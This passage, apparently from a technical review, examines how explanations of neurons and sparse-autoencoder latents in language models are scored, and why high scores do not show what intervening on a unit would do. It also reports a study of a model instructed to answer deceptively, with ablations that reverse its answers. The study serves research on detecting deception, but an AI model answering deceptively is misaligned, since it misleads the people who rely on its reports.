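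The same test is very good at detecting the opposite mistake, an explanation that is too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to both years and the explanation is "2000", there is only a 1 in 32 chance that all five activating texts contain "2000", assuming the years are equally common. Otherwise, the simulator misses at least one strong activation. The correlation score therefore rewards recall much more than precision, and researchers who select explanations by score will tend to favour broad ones.

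*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. The problem gets worse with larger SAEs, whose latents are active in fewer and more specific contexts. A few random texts are then even less likely to include cases that fit a broad explanation but where the latent is inactive.

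Using far more random text would fix this in principle, but it makes the score very sensitive to the simulator's errors. Suppose a unit is active on one token in 1,000 and the explanation is exactly right. If the simulator predicts activity on every active token but also on 1% of inactive ones, it makes about ten false predictions of activity for every correct one, and the correlation is only 0.30. A low score on random text may therefore reflect a poor simulator rather than a poor explanation.

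Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, offer a way to include rare cases without distorting the score. They worked with neurons in image models, for which crowd workers judge whether a concept is present. Earlier studies had mostly shown workers the images that activate a neuron most, which measures only recall. Labelling a whole dataset to get the true correlation would cost about $600 for a single explanation, and a small random sample may contain no examples of the concept at all. Their solution is importance sampling, which uses the identity

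$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

Here $h(x)$ is the product of an image's activation and its concept label, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of $h(x)$ over the dataset distribution $P$ is the correlation $\rho$. The researchers drew images from another distribution, $Q$, that gives informative images a higher probability, and then weighted each image by $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the uneven sampling. Under the best $Q$, an image's probability is proportional to the size of $h(x)$. Since the labels are unknown in advance, the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, the image model that had served as a simulator in the ResNet-50 study.

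This gave the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, and a better way of combining several workers' answers reduced the number of labels needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two changes reduced the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720.

The experiments covered only vision models, but the same correction would work for text. In the example of the two years, a researcher could draw half of the test texts from the 0.1% that contain "2001", and give each of these a weight of 0.002 and each of the others a weight of about 2. The test would include plenty of the texts that expose the mistake, but their combined weight would match how often they occur in ordinary text.

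### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate the passages where a latent is active from those where it isn't. Latents are inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of the variance in a latent's activation comes from whether it is active at all. Simulation also requires predicting how strong the activation is.

In detection, a scoring model receives the explanation and five passages at a time, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. The latent is active on the marked tokens in some passages and inactive on them in others. For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active passages per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random inactive passages. Guessing would score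 0.5.

These tests are cheap enough to cover weaker activity. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they cost about $600 to $700 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Testing weaker activity reveals explanations that fit only the strongest activations. One latent responds to "buffer" and, more weakly, to "buff" and the television character Buffy. An explanation written from the top passages mentioned only the concept of a buffer and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. One written from passages across the whole activation range scored 0.95 and 0.93. But using the whole range to write an explanation does not always help. For a latent about food, the explainer identified no clear pattern in passages from the whole range and wrote an explanation that scored little better than chance, while the one based on top passages scored 0.89 on both tests.

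Differences between an explanation's fuzzing and detection scores can show what kind of mistake it makes. The explanation "verbs that link a subject to additional information" correctly described the kind of token that activated one latent, but not the contexts in which it did so. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" was a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs also appear in many passages where the latent is inactive.

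Across 800 explanations, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the correlation score from simulation, and detection had one of 0.44. But a high fuzzing score doesn't guarantee a high correlation score. One latent's explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to predict which parts of each address would activate the latent.

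Both tests still use randomly chosen inactive passages, so they share the weakness of the original test. If one in 200 inactive passages contained the word "stop", the explanation "stop" for the "don't stop" unit would produce half an error on average among 100 inactive passages, lowering accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. If all the inactive passages contained "stop" in other phrases, detection accuracy would fall to 50%.

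The remedy is to include hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on 50 random inactive passages and up to 50 others where another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. But *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, still uses random inactive texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues rate successful prediction on unseen active and inactive texts as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they require hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

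Another way to show that an explanation is too broad is to have a language model write new texts from it, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their input test. EleutherAI found that, for a significant fraction of its explanations, these texts did not activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* gives an example from Neuronpedia of a latent whose explanation is about web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation did not activate the latent at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

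### Scores that do not need the explanation

A score is evidence for an explanation only if the test is hard to pass without that explanation. Chen checked whether simple rules that ignore the explanation could pass.

OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating texts for each neuron first. A rule that predicts activity on every token in those five texts and none elsewhere, without using the explanations, had an average correlation of 0.227 over Chen's 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the explanations, averaged 0.160. This casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because even a rule that predicts each text's true average activation for all of its tokens averaged only 0.288. Rules that make the same prediction for every token in a text can score high only when the neuron is active throughout a passage. If it is active on a single token in each of five 64-token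 fragments, and nowhere in the other five, the best possible rule of this kind scores $1/\sqrt{127}$, or about 0.09.

The fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia had a larger flaw. Their active passages are 17-token excerpts, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. Chen's rule answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 latents from GPT-2 small, it was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in inactive passages fall at random positions instead, the rule's accuracy is 88.0%. The rule made few mistakes, and the language models rarely shared them, so there is no sign that they relied on this cue.

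Chen also built a fairer test from ordinary web text, cut at random points. Over 49 latents, a commercial model called Jev predicted activity with an average correlation of 0.331 when it used the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among latents. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore help to predict activity, but the squares of the two averages for the right explanations correspond to only about 11% and 4% of the variance.

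The choice of texts also matters when researchers compare SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices account for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture does. A large difference is more convincing when the scores come from a single pipeline. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average classification score of 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to have sparse activity and 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. Some of that gap may still come from a lenient test, since overly broad explanations are hardest to detect for units that are rarely active.

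### Texts that fit but do not activate the latent

An explanation can also fail because the latent responds to only some of the texts that seem to belong to its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. Instead of using an explanation, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Sensitivity resembles the precision that Huang and colleagues measured, except that the activating passages define the concept.

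Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they examined, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these high-scoring latents, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24. Some of the disagreement came from latents that looked interpretable but had received low scores. Tian and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to noise in the scoring.

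To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, human judges compared passages with a latent's activating examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The latents were evidently responding to some difference that people did not notice.

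One known cause is absorption, in which a specialised latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because a separate algebra latent is active there. The description "mathematics" fits every passage that activates the general latent, and random inactive passages seldom include the algebra that would show the description is too broad. The true description, "mathematics except algebra", would be hard to guess from activating passages alone.

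This problem, like that of overly broad explanations, grows with the size of the SAE. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were active too rarely or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. At the largest size, this removed 79% of the latents.

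### High scores from random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether explanations can score well for a model that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several random versions. One had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they used the trained model but gave it a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

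Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. For the models with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random results overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively poorly. Earlier work on a one-layer transformer had found the same. The overlap therefore occurs in the larger models that researchers most want to understand, but not in every model.

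The latents from random models have a simple explanation. In one untrained model, a latent was active on the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A random network can carry this information because it still processes each word in the same way every time. Suppose that a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of properties of which only a few are present, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

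$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ has not, so an SAE can still find the properties. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks with nonlinear layers preserve this kind of structure and may strengthen it.

A defender of the scores can therefore reply that they are correct, because the latent does respond to "trainers" and an accurate description of that response deserves a high score. The control supports this reply, since the scores fell sharply once words no longer had consistent vectors. Scores are also lower when the SAE is untrained. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the latents of a random SAE had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained one and 0.51 for random explanations.

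This reply supports using the score to test descriptions of a latent's inputs, but it weakens the case that a high score shows what the latent does. A transformer with random weights is extremely bad at predicting text, so its latents play no part in any learned skill, yet their explanations can still score highly. In random models, explanations scored lower for latents activated by more varied tokens, whereas trained models also had high-scoring latents activated by varied tokens. An accurate explanation that covers many different words is therefore better evidence of something the model has learned than an equally accurate one for a single word.

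### One description for many latents

A correct description may fit more than one unit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents in 18 layers of the two models.

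McCann measures how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to. Identifying one of 722 latents takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, about as much as in a choice among seven equally likely latents.

Detection gives the same score to any two latents that have the same label and are active on the same test passages, because the test uses only the label and the pattern of activity. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For two latents $f$ and $g$ that are often active together, a judge reads the explanation of $f$ along with one passage that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$. The score is the proportion of such pairs in which the judge gives the first passage the higher probability of activating $f$. If both latents respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns"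 would score about 0.5, even if it scores well on ordinary detection. McCann has not yet tried the score on real explanations.

The 82.1% figure may not apply to latents in general. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern grammatical number or gender, so the latents were probably more alike than a random selection would be. But a full SAE has far more latents to tell apart, and McCann expects automated explanations to be at least as repetitive as the experts' labels.

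Shared labels may be correct, since a model may represent plural nouns in many layers. But the experts' notes show differences that the labels leave out. Some "plural nouns" latents were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted particular words such as "are" and "were". The 101 latents come from two models, so at least one model has more than 50 of them. A researcher who wanted to change how that model handles plurals would have dozens of candidates and couldn't use the label to choose among them.

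## Whether activation data can determine the effect of changing a unit

Even if an explanation had none of these faults and predicted a unit's activation exactly on every text, someone who wanted to change the activation would still need to know how the later layers would respond. Records of a model's activity on natural texts may not contain that information, however many texts they cover.

Suppose a model has two internal quantities, $x$ and $y$, that are equal on every natural text. One version of the model outputs $x$ and another outputs $y$. On natural texts, the two versions have identical internal activity and outputs, and $x$ has a correlation of 1 with the output in both. But if a researcher raises $x$ by 1 and leaves $y$ alone, the output rises by 1 in the first version and stays the same in the second. The researcher therefore can't tell from the correlation which version they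 have.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that the problem is general. The paper examines how researchers choose latents for a task. They usually rank latents by how closely their activations are associated with some behaviour of the model, then steer with the top latents or ablate them. The ranking is observational evidence, but they use it to choose an intervention.

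### Directions that natural texts never test

Let $H$ be the list of all the numbers in a layer's activity on a text, and let $F(H)$ be a number in the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention changes $H$ to $H + \Delta(H)$, where $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. Steering makes the same edit on every text. Ablation subtracts whatever the latent contributes, so the edit is larger where the latent is more active. Guo and colleagues study the average first-order effect of an edit, which they call its attribution:

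$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes with each number in $H$. If the log-probability rises by 0.02 per unit of movement along a latent's direction, and steering moves the activity by 3 in that direction, the first-order effect is an increase of 0.06.

Now take the differences between the layer's activity on one natural text and on another, and let $V$ be the set of all directions that combinations of these differences can produce. In the model with two quantities, $V$ contains only the directions in which $x$ and $y$ change by the same amount. Choose a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to everything in $V$, let $h_1$ be the activity on some natural text, and define a second model by

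$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1).$$

On any natural text, $h - h_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two models give the same output. But under the second model, the attribution is $\alpha(\Delta) + \bar u \cdot \zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If $\bar u$ lies even partly outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give the attribution any value (their Proposition 1). Observational data therefore determine neither the size nor the sign of the average edit's first-order effect, unless that edit is a combination of differences that natural texts produce.

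In the model with two quantities, the altered versions are $x + t(x - y)$ for any number $t$. They all output $x$ on natural texts, but raising $x$ by 1 changes the output by $1 + t$. Setting $t = 0$ gives the version that outputs $x$, and $t = -1$ gives the one that outputs $y$. With $t = -3$, raising $x$ by 1 lowers the output by 2.

The proposition also covers full effects, because the added term is a straight line, so it shifts the average effect of an edit of any size by the same $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. Assuming that the output responds smoothly doesn't help, because a straight line is smooth. Guo and colleagues built on an argument about the gradients of classifiers from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). That paper showed that people can easily manipulate widely used explanation methods and so should not treat them as proof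 that a decision process is fair.

To see whether real edits leave $V$, Guo and colleagues compared small groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. In each of the four models they studied, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions that a group's prompts produced. But no group had more than eleven prompts, which can produce at most ten independent directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The figure therefore doesn't show how many directions a large corpus would cover.

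With enough varied texts, $V$ might include every direction, so Proposition 1 would no longer apply, but the data could still be insufficient. Suppose that $y$ always equals $x^2$ instead of $x$. The activations from natural texts then lie on a curve, and differences between points on the curve span the plane. A model that outputs $x$ and one that outputs $x + (y - x^2)$ still agree on every text, but only the second responds when a researcher changes $y$ alone. The data would be enough if natural texts also produced small departures from the curve, or if researchers knew something about what the later layers can compute. Lewontin similarly objected to drawing conclusions about environments that a population doesn't contain.

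This difficulty also arises outside neural networks. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of causal knowledge, corresponding to seeing, doing and imagining. They prove that for almost all systems of causes, knowledge of one kind is not enough to answer every question of the next kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same hierarchy to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that observations can establish associations between a component and the model's behaviour, and that interventions can support claims about how an edit changes that behaviour over a set of prompts.

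### Why the argument covers explanation scores

Guo and colleagues did not test written explanations, but their argument applies to such explanations. Replacing $F$ with $F_\zeta$ changes neither the texts nor the unit's activations, so the explainer would write the same explanation, the simulator would make the same predictions, and the correlation score would be the same. Even a perfect score of 1 would not change.

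The correlation score uses less information than the rankings that Guo and colleagues studied, because it does not depend on the model's outputs. A ranking by correlation with the output would change if the model's outputs on natural texts changed. An explanation that scores 0.9 would still score 0.9 if a researcher replaced all the later layers with ones that do not use the unit.

A perfect simulation of a unit could replace it without changing the network's output, because the activations would stay the same. Steering and ablation change the activations, so a high score does not establish what effect they would have.

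Input descriptions can still be evidence of function. Proposition 1 allows the later layers to compute almost anything, but training selects layers that help to predict text. Guessing a latent's effects from its inputs would have been at least roughly right for most of the latents that Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared. But such a guess depends on an assumption about trained networks, and researchers need evidence other than the score to judge how reliable that assumption is.

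### Three reasons why a probe can be wrong

A ranking doesn't predict how much an edit will change the output. To get a prediction from observational data, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which here means the best straight line from one measurement of the activity to the output across natural texts. For each latent, they measured how far the activity at the prompt's final token points along the latent's direction. The slope of the line times the average change in this measurement gives the probe's prediction, $\rho(\Delta)$. Their Theorem 1 splits its error into three parts:

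$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

The first part, $s$, arises when the response is curved. A straight line through the outputs on different texts has one slope, but on any of those texts the output may respond to a small change at a rate different from that slope. For example, a latent might have almost no influence on a logit when it is weakly active and a strong influence when it is highly active.

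The second part, $c$, comes from other quantities that are correlated with the unit. On natural texts, these quantities change along with the probe's measurement, whereas the edit changes only the latent. If two latents are active on the same passages and only one raises the answer's probability, a probe on the other will still have a positive slope.

The third part, $e$, arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Ablation removes more from texts where the latent is more active. If the output is also most sensitive to the latent on those texts, multiplying the average edit by the average slope underestimates the effect. For steering, $e$ is zero because the edit is the same on every text.

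Guo and colleagues give an example of each error occurring alone. The table adds the full effect of each edit, which is easy to calculate. Where $x$ has two possible values, both values are equally common.

| Source of error | Natural texts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
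| Other quantities | $x = y$ | $y$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit varies with sensitivity | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the output is 0 on half of the texts and 1 on the other half, so the probe's slope is 0.5. The average edit is −1, so the probe's prediction is −0.5. The gradient is $x/2$, which is 1 on the texts where $x$ is 2. The edit on those texts is −2, so the first-order effect is −2 there and 0 on the rest, or −1 on average. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the texts, so the full effect is −0.5 on average. The probe's prediction matches this exactly, and the first-order estimate is twice as large. The theorem measures a probe's error against a local effect, and only real interventions can show which prediction is better for a change as large as an ablation.

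### Computing effects from gradients

Proposition 1 concerns what someone could learn from activations and outputs alone. Researchers who study a language model usually also have its weights, so they know exactly what the later layers compute. Bareinboim and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote to their general result. Scientists who know a system's mechanisms, as they may in Newtonian physics, can calculate or simulate the effect of an intervention.

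For language models the calculation is cheap. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a method that estimates the effects of a very large number of interventions at once. Take the prompts "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which "Mary" should complete, and a copy in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". To find out which components carry the difference, a researcher can copy one activation from the first prompt into a run on the second and check whether the logit for "Mary" rises relative to the one for "John". This requires a new run for every activation. Nanda's method replaces all these runs with the estimate

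$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}}) \times \text{gradient at } a_{\text{second}}.$$

One ordinary run of the model, called a forward pass, on each prompt gives the activations. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, then gives the gradient for every activation. For a 100-token prompt and the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL, which move information between tokens, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation 30,000-fold. Setting activations to zero doesn't require a second prompt. One forward and one backward pass on each of 1,000 texts would give the gradient for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, replacing billions of separate interventions.

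Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test more rigorously. It works fairly well for small changes, such as replacing the output of one attention head, but badly for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream at a token. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) reports that a method based on these estimates did better than all existing methods at finding the group of components that perform a task.

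Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared the gradient estimates with real interventions and found two ways in which the estimates miss important components. The first is saturation. If a later function is flat around the current activation, the gradient is close to zero, even though a larger change would move the function off the flat stretch. The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. For example, if the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. They corrected part of each problem, and they recommend verifying the highest-ranked components by intervening on them. They also intervened on random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

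Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network after the component. For a single activation that changes by $\delta$, they add a second term to the estimate:

$$\text{effect} \approx F'\delta + \tfrac12 F''\delta^2.$$

In the ablation example from the table, $F'\delta$ is −2 on the texts where the latent is active, and the second term is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 4 = 1$. The corrected estimate is −1, which is the true effect on those texts. The correction requires one more backward pass. When the second term is close in size to the first, the error may be as large as the estimate. Splitting a large change into several steps improves the estimate further, and on Llama-3.1 8B five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

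### Probes and gradients against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, using one SAE for each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the antonym of a word, finding the last letter of a word, and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. One method they used to choose latents, FDFI, estimates how much each latent matters for predicting the output while allowing for correlations among latents.

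For very slight steering with the latents that had the largest probe slopes, the probes overestimated the effect by a median factor of about 130 to 400. The gradient's median error was about 0.1% or less, which is almost guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the rate of change for a very small step. The probes' overestimate is more informative, since it shows that nearly all of the effect a probe attributes to a latent can come from curvature and other quantities.

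They also tested much larger steps with the latents FDFI had chosen. At a step equal to a latent's highest activation on the test prompts, the gradient gave the right sign for about 95% to 98% of latents and the probe for 65% to 83%. At five times that step, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most latents. It is a separate question whether such large changes reveal much about a unit's normal role.

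Ablation is a harder test of gradients because it removes the latent's whole contribution. The table shows how often each method predicted the sign of the change in the answer's log-probability, and how closely its predictions correlated with the actual changes.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
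| Gemma-2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradients predicted the signs of the effects well in all four models, but they predicted the sizes much less well in the two Gemma models.

The probes' figures, all below the 50% expected by chance, understate their accuracy because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong whenever the real effect is not zero. The probe uses only the final token, so it predicts zero for any latent that is inactive there, even if ablating the latent at earlier tokens has a large effect. A fairer comparison excludes latents for which either the probe's or the gradient's prediction is negligible. Among the 331 remaining combinations of latent and task, the two average predictions had the same sign in 217, or 66%. That is better than chance, but it is poor support for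 an edit whose direction matters.

Giving the probe information about earlier tokens didn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues fitted probes to measurements averaged over the whole prompt, hardly any predictions were zero, but 16% to 54% still had the opposite sign to the gradient, depending on the model and the measurement. Some of these disagreements are probably noise from small samples. Among the combinations where both the final-token probe's slope and the gradient were statistically distinguishable from zero, 49 of 221 had opposite signs.

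The difference also affects which latents a researcher would choose. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues identified which of the latents selected by FDFI had the largest steering effect when the step equalled the latent's highest activation. The gradient ranked that latent first in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe in 1. Random choice would have picked it in about 3. The researchers also selected groups of up to ten latents by several methods and ablated them on new prompts. The groups chosen by gradient changed the output more than those chosen by correlation with the output in all 28 cases, and more than those chosen by FDFI in 23, though the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically secure. The ablation comparison somewhat favours gradients, because the researchers picked the gradient groups to have the largest predicted ablation effect.

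### The "Turkish" example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected and ranked 39 latents for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating its top-ranked latent raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large.

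The gradient predicted both results fairly well. In the standardised units that Guo and colleagues use for log-probability, it predicted a change of 0.012 for the first latent and 0.224 for the 23rd, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The 23rd latent was lowering the probability of the correct answer on this prompt, which can't be inferred from its rank. The effect was much weaker on two similar prompts, where ablating the same latent raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and that of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy.

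The example shows what can happen, but not how often, because Guo and colleagues selected it after seeing their overall results. Their rule required the latents chosen by the gradient to have a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI, and only one combination of model and task qualified. The gradient method also failed on the Italian prompt. For two groups of ten latents, its individual predictions summed to log-probability increases of 0.176 and 0.316, but ablating each whole group lowered the log-probability by 0.142 and 0.066, respectively.

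### Whether activations can still help

A separate experiment suggests that activation data can help find causes even if they don't determine effects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of Gemma-2 9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched that of a probe that detects truth in the model's activity. They then used gradients to rank the latents by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common, but fewer than one would be expected by chance.

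Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and ablating random latents reversed 1%. But the probe's ranking compared only the latents' directions, not how active they were. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 latents by combining each latent's direction with its activations, without using the model's gradients. Ablating these reversed 17.6% of the answers, more than ablating the 16 on both lists.

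This result is consistent with Proposition 1, which rules out inferring an effect with certainty from activation data alone but doesn't establish how accurately the data can predict the effect in a trained model. Tiwari and colleagues also started from a probe trained to detect truth, which linked their selection to the behaviour they wanted to change. An explanation's correlation score has no such link to any particular output.

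Gradients provide the information about effects that activation data lacks, but they don't by themselves describe a unit's function. A single backward pass, which takes little compute, gives the local effect of every unit on one number in the output, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". This works well for finding which units affect a chosen answer. To write an output description, however, a researcher starts with a chosen unit and needs to find which outputs it affects. Changing the unit and running the model forward, as TokenChange does, is usually more efficient for that.

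## Whether well-scored explanations predict effects in tests

The proof by Guo and colleagues shows that activation data can mislead people about a unit's effects, but not how often this happens in real models. Other researchers have looked for direct evidence by changing the activations of units that have written explanations and checking whether the output changes as the explanations suggest.

### Swapping activations between prompts

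Huang and colleagues audited the best-scoring explanations in OpenAI's release and also ran an intervention test on GPT-2 XL. In their main example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and the correct completion is "2024". To test a neuron, they run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation, then run the 2023 prompt again with the neuron held at that value. If the later layers rely on this neuron for the year in the prompt, the model should now output "2001".

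Their measure is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the prompt that the model completes, $s$ is the prompt that supplies the activation, $M(s)$ is the normal answer to $s$, and $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ is the answer to $b$ after the swap. Each task had 256 pairs, built from at least 30 words or numbers that GPT-2 XL normally handles correctly, so a low accuracy can't mean that the model was unable to do the task.

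Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they also swapped groups of neurons at once. They chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of the release's explanations and wrote two tasks for each. The table gives one task per concept, and its third column converts each share into a number of neurons in an average layer of 6,400.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Neurons per layer | Example of a task |
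|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | 832 | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" → 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | 576 | "…so I believe last night they also" → played |
| Locations | 4% | 256 | "The capital of Canada is" → Ottawa |
| Names of people | 1% | 64 | "Alice didn't come because" → she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | 19 | "Yesterday was Wednesday… Today is" → Thursday |
| Plurals | 0.1% | 6 | "We saw the trees, which" → were |

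For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. One ranking put the neurons with GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of the concept first. Another used recorded activations instead, favouring neurons that were strongly active on the concept's tokens and weakly active on the other tokens in the test prompts. As a control, they also picked neurons at random.

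On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. They did better only on numbers, and choosing neurons by their recorded activations worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

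### How much the swap test counts against the score

Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using the release to find neurons to edit would do about as well by choosing neurons at random.

The evidence is better for correlation itself. The ranking by recorded activations is observational, since it uses no information about the model's output. It is close to what a correlation score would measure if the explanation matched the concept exactly and the simulator made no mistakes. A defender can therefore argue that correlation with a concept is a good guide to function, and that GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to that correlation. However, the comparison gives the recorded activations an advantage, because they came from the same prompts as the swaps, while GPT-4's scores came from ten passages of general text.

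The test also provides little evidence about scores above 0.8. About 1,700 neurons score that high, an average of only 35 per layer across all subjects, while the smallest group in the test, 1% of a layer, has 64. For time expressions, an average layer has only 19 neurons with a relevant explanation, so most neurons in even the smallest group would have had explanations about something else. Such shortages may be part of the reason numbers did best, but they can't be the whole reason, because verbs have 576 explanations per layer and still did no better than chance.

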